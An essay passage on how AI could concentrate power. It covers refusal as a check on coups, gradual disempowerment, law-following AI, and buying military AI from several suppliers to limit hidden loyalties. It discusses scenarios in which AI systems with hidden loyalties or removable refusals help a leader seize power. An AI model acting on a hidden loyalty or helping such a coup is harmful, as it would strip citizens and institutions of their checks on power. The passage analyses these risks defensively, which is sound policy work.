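However, one refusal does not always stop a plan. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how, in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his nearly 500 men that they had to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and that older men who did not feel up to it could step aside. About a dozen did so, and the others killed about 1,500 people that day. The battalion could easily spare the men who refused, and they had no free court, parliament or newspaper to go to. Refusal is a strong check when a plan needs almost everyone, or when the people who refuse can reach someone with the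 power to act.

### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could also lose their influence without any person or AI system trying to seize power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI does more of this work, each institution has less reason to respond to people. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, which would help them replace more workers.

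Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which focuses on labour and compares AI to oil. Political scientists have found that governments that get most of their revenue from oil often become less accountable to their citizens, because they don't need to tax them. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies that earn most of their money from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people's education, health and freedom. Forethought also mentions this problem and thinks it would leave citizens less able to resist a coup.

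Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue by taxing workers' wages and spending. A strike by half the workforce would cost it about 40 percent of its income while it lasted. If taxes on AI companies later replaced most of that revenue, so that workers supplied only 10 percent, the same strike would cost it 5 percent. The government could wait for the strikers to run out of money. If AI systems also ran the trains and power stations, the strike might not inconvenience anybody.

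The comparison with oil is only suggestive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government has remained accountable to its citizens, so the effect of oil depends heavily on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. Political scientists still dispute how strong that effect is. People can also have political influence without economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote.

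But votes matter only while those in office accept the result, and today they accept it partly because police, soldiers and officials would not help them ignore it. Pensioners therefore rely on other people to protect their votes. A country could preserve pensioners' influence by continuing to employ people as police, soldiers and officials, even if machines did nearly everything else.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing over decisions does not by itself show that people have lost power permanently, because they might keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Checking for these three things is a useful test in any particular case. A ministry that uses AI to decide benefit claims can go back to human decisions if it still employs people who know how to judge a claim. Ten years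 after the last of them retires, it may have the legal right to switch the system off but no practical way to do so.

It would be hard to hold anyone to account for such a loss. Each minister could truthfully say that she automated one office to save money. Hayward had this kind of harm in mind when she objected to looking only for culprits. The best time to ask questions is before each change, when a parliament can still require a plan for reversing it.

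### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems take over work from people who could refuse, their designers could make the systems refuse too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI agents should obey important laws even when the person they work for tells them not to, especially in government work. They warned that agents without this limit could become "AI henchmen". Fear of prison may make a human henchman hesitate, but a machine has no such fear, so someone has to design the refusal in advance. They also argued that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Such duties might help with command responsibility, because a commander could then answer for a weapon's breach of the law.

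An AI system would still have to know what the law requires, which is hardest in a crisis, when courts, ministers and legislators may disagree. Forethought considers three ways to settle unclear cases, and each has a weakness:

- The system could follow what the authors of its rules intended. The authors could then rely on intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
- It could follow the rulings of a court or committee. If judges today claimed the right to run the country, the army would probably ignore them, but obedient machines would not.
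- It could interpret the text itself. Someone might then find a loophole that no reasonable person would accept.

Forethought recommends testing AI systems on a very wide range of unusual cases before anyone relies on them. This would reduce surprises, but a leader planning a coup would look for a case the testers had missed.

A leader can also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of its members. An obedient machine might have treated every later decree as valid. Or someone could give a machine false information, such as a report that the legislators in a building are armed attackers. A soldier at the door can see that they aren't, but a machine might have only the information its controllers give it.

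Sometimes it is better if people don't enforce a law. In the 1850s some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape from slavery, a crime under the Fugitive Slave Act. Perfect obedience to the law would have sent the rescuers to prison. A narrower rule, under which machines refuse to help with serious crimes and with attacks on courts, parliaments and elections, would avoid some of these outcomes and be easier to test.

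An AI system that only refused to help with a coup would not replace a soldier or official who could also report it. Forethought therefore suggests that systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would require someone to alert whom the leader doesn't control. Alerts would also produce false alarms, since an officer planning a defence against a coup might ask similar questions.

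### Several suppliers and limits on command

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer's hidden loyalty or mistake affects every system. This reduces the danger that all the machines behave alike, but it can increase a different danger. Suppose each developer's systems have a 5 percent chance of a hidden loyalty, and these chances are independent:

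1. With one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody secretly controls every system.
2. With three suppliers, the chance that all three have a hidden loyalty is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 8,000.
3. The chance that at least one of the three has a hidden loyalty is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 14 percent.

Three suppliers are much safer than one if a plot needs all the systems, but less safe than one if a third of the systems would be enough. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Each supplier's share must therefore be small enough for the others to defeat, and they must be willing to do so.

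The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If all three use one company's model to write their software, one fault could affect all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that institutions that share models or infrastructure may fail together. A government can also weaken independence, as the Pentagon may have done by excluding Anthropic for refusing its terms. If the remaining suppliers learn to accept whatever the government asks, having three of them adds little.

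Another remedy is to limit how many autonomous weapons any one person can command. Human officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general would still need to persuade the officers. A large operation could instead require approval from several officials, and a court could have the power to stop it. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising at home, and they could refuse.

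The main objection to shared command is that it could be too slow. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, partly because a missile attack might leave only minutes to respond, and generals could make the same argument about drone swarms. Leaders also appoint the officers who would share command with them, so requiring five approvals would do little to restrain a president who chose all five people for their loyalty. A ban on using AI soldiers at home could fail if a leader described protesters as foreign agents.

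All these remedies depend partly on the leaders they would restrain, who could weaken or remove them. Forethought gives three reasons for hope. First, some limits are hard for one person to remove, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms alone and other powerful people would resist losing their share in decisions. Second, some leaders would never plan a coup but might take an easy opportunity, so removing such opportunities could prevent most attempts. Third, nobody knows who will have the chance to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to want limits on everyone. They are more likely to see it that way while several countries, parties and companies still have similar prospects, because a leader who is already far ahead has much less reason to fear someone else's coup.

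### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that the three authors themselves concede the danger depends on AI far more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that many catastrophic scenarios assume capabilities nobody has demonstrated, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. A drone that can find a tank does not show that an army could do without mechanics, drivers or supply clerks. AI has improved quickly since 2025, but mostly at work done on a computer. It therefore seems closer to replacing officials than soldiers, and a decision to automate an audit office may deserve more attention than the prospect of robot battalions.

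Sceptics also expect institutions to adapt. After Nixon resigned, Congress passed new laws on ethics and the appointment of special prosecutors. Before AI can replace officials and soldiers, legislators could require human staff in electoral offices and human officers in every military unit. Armies are also cautious about weapons they don't trust. These are good reasons not to treat the outcome as settled. But Congress took more than four years to pass those laws, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could make technology change much faster than institutions normally do. If legislators wait for a first attempt to seize power, it may succeed before they act.

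Human soldiers have also obeyed terrible orders many times, and all of the 200 or so successful coups between 1950 and 2010 relied on them. A fair comparison is between imperfect machines and real soldiers, who do not always recognise unlawful orders or refuse them. The South Korean officers who held back in 2024 served a democracy and could expect judges and journalists to ask what they had done. In countries without those institutions, replacing soldiers with machines might remove only a weak check on those in power.

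Some roboticists think machines could behave better than people. Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot would not kill out of fear, anger or revenge, and that it could wait to be certain of a target because it need not protect its own life. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. A machine that recorded every shot and sent the record to an independent inspector would provide much better evidence of such acts than most of them would.

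That advantage depends on who can change the machine and its records. Some men in Calley's platoon would not shoot, and he had no quick way to change that. If an army's robots refuse unlawful orders but one official can install an update that removes the refusal, they will refuse only as long as he wants them to. Arkin's argument is much stronger if several people outside the chain of command must approve each update and can see what it changes.
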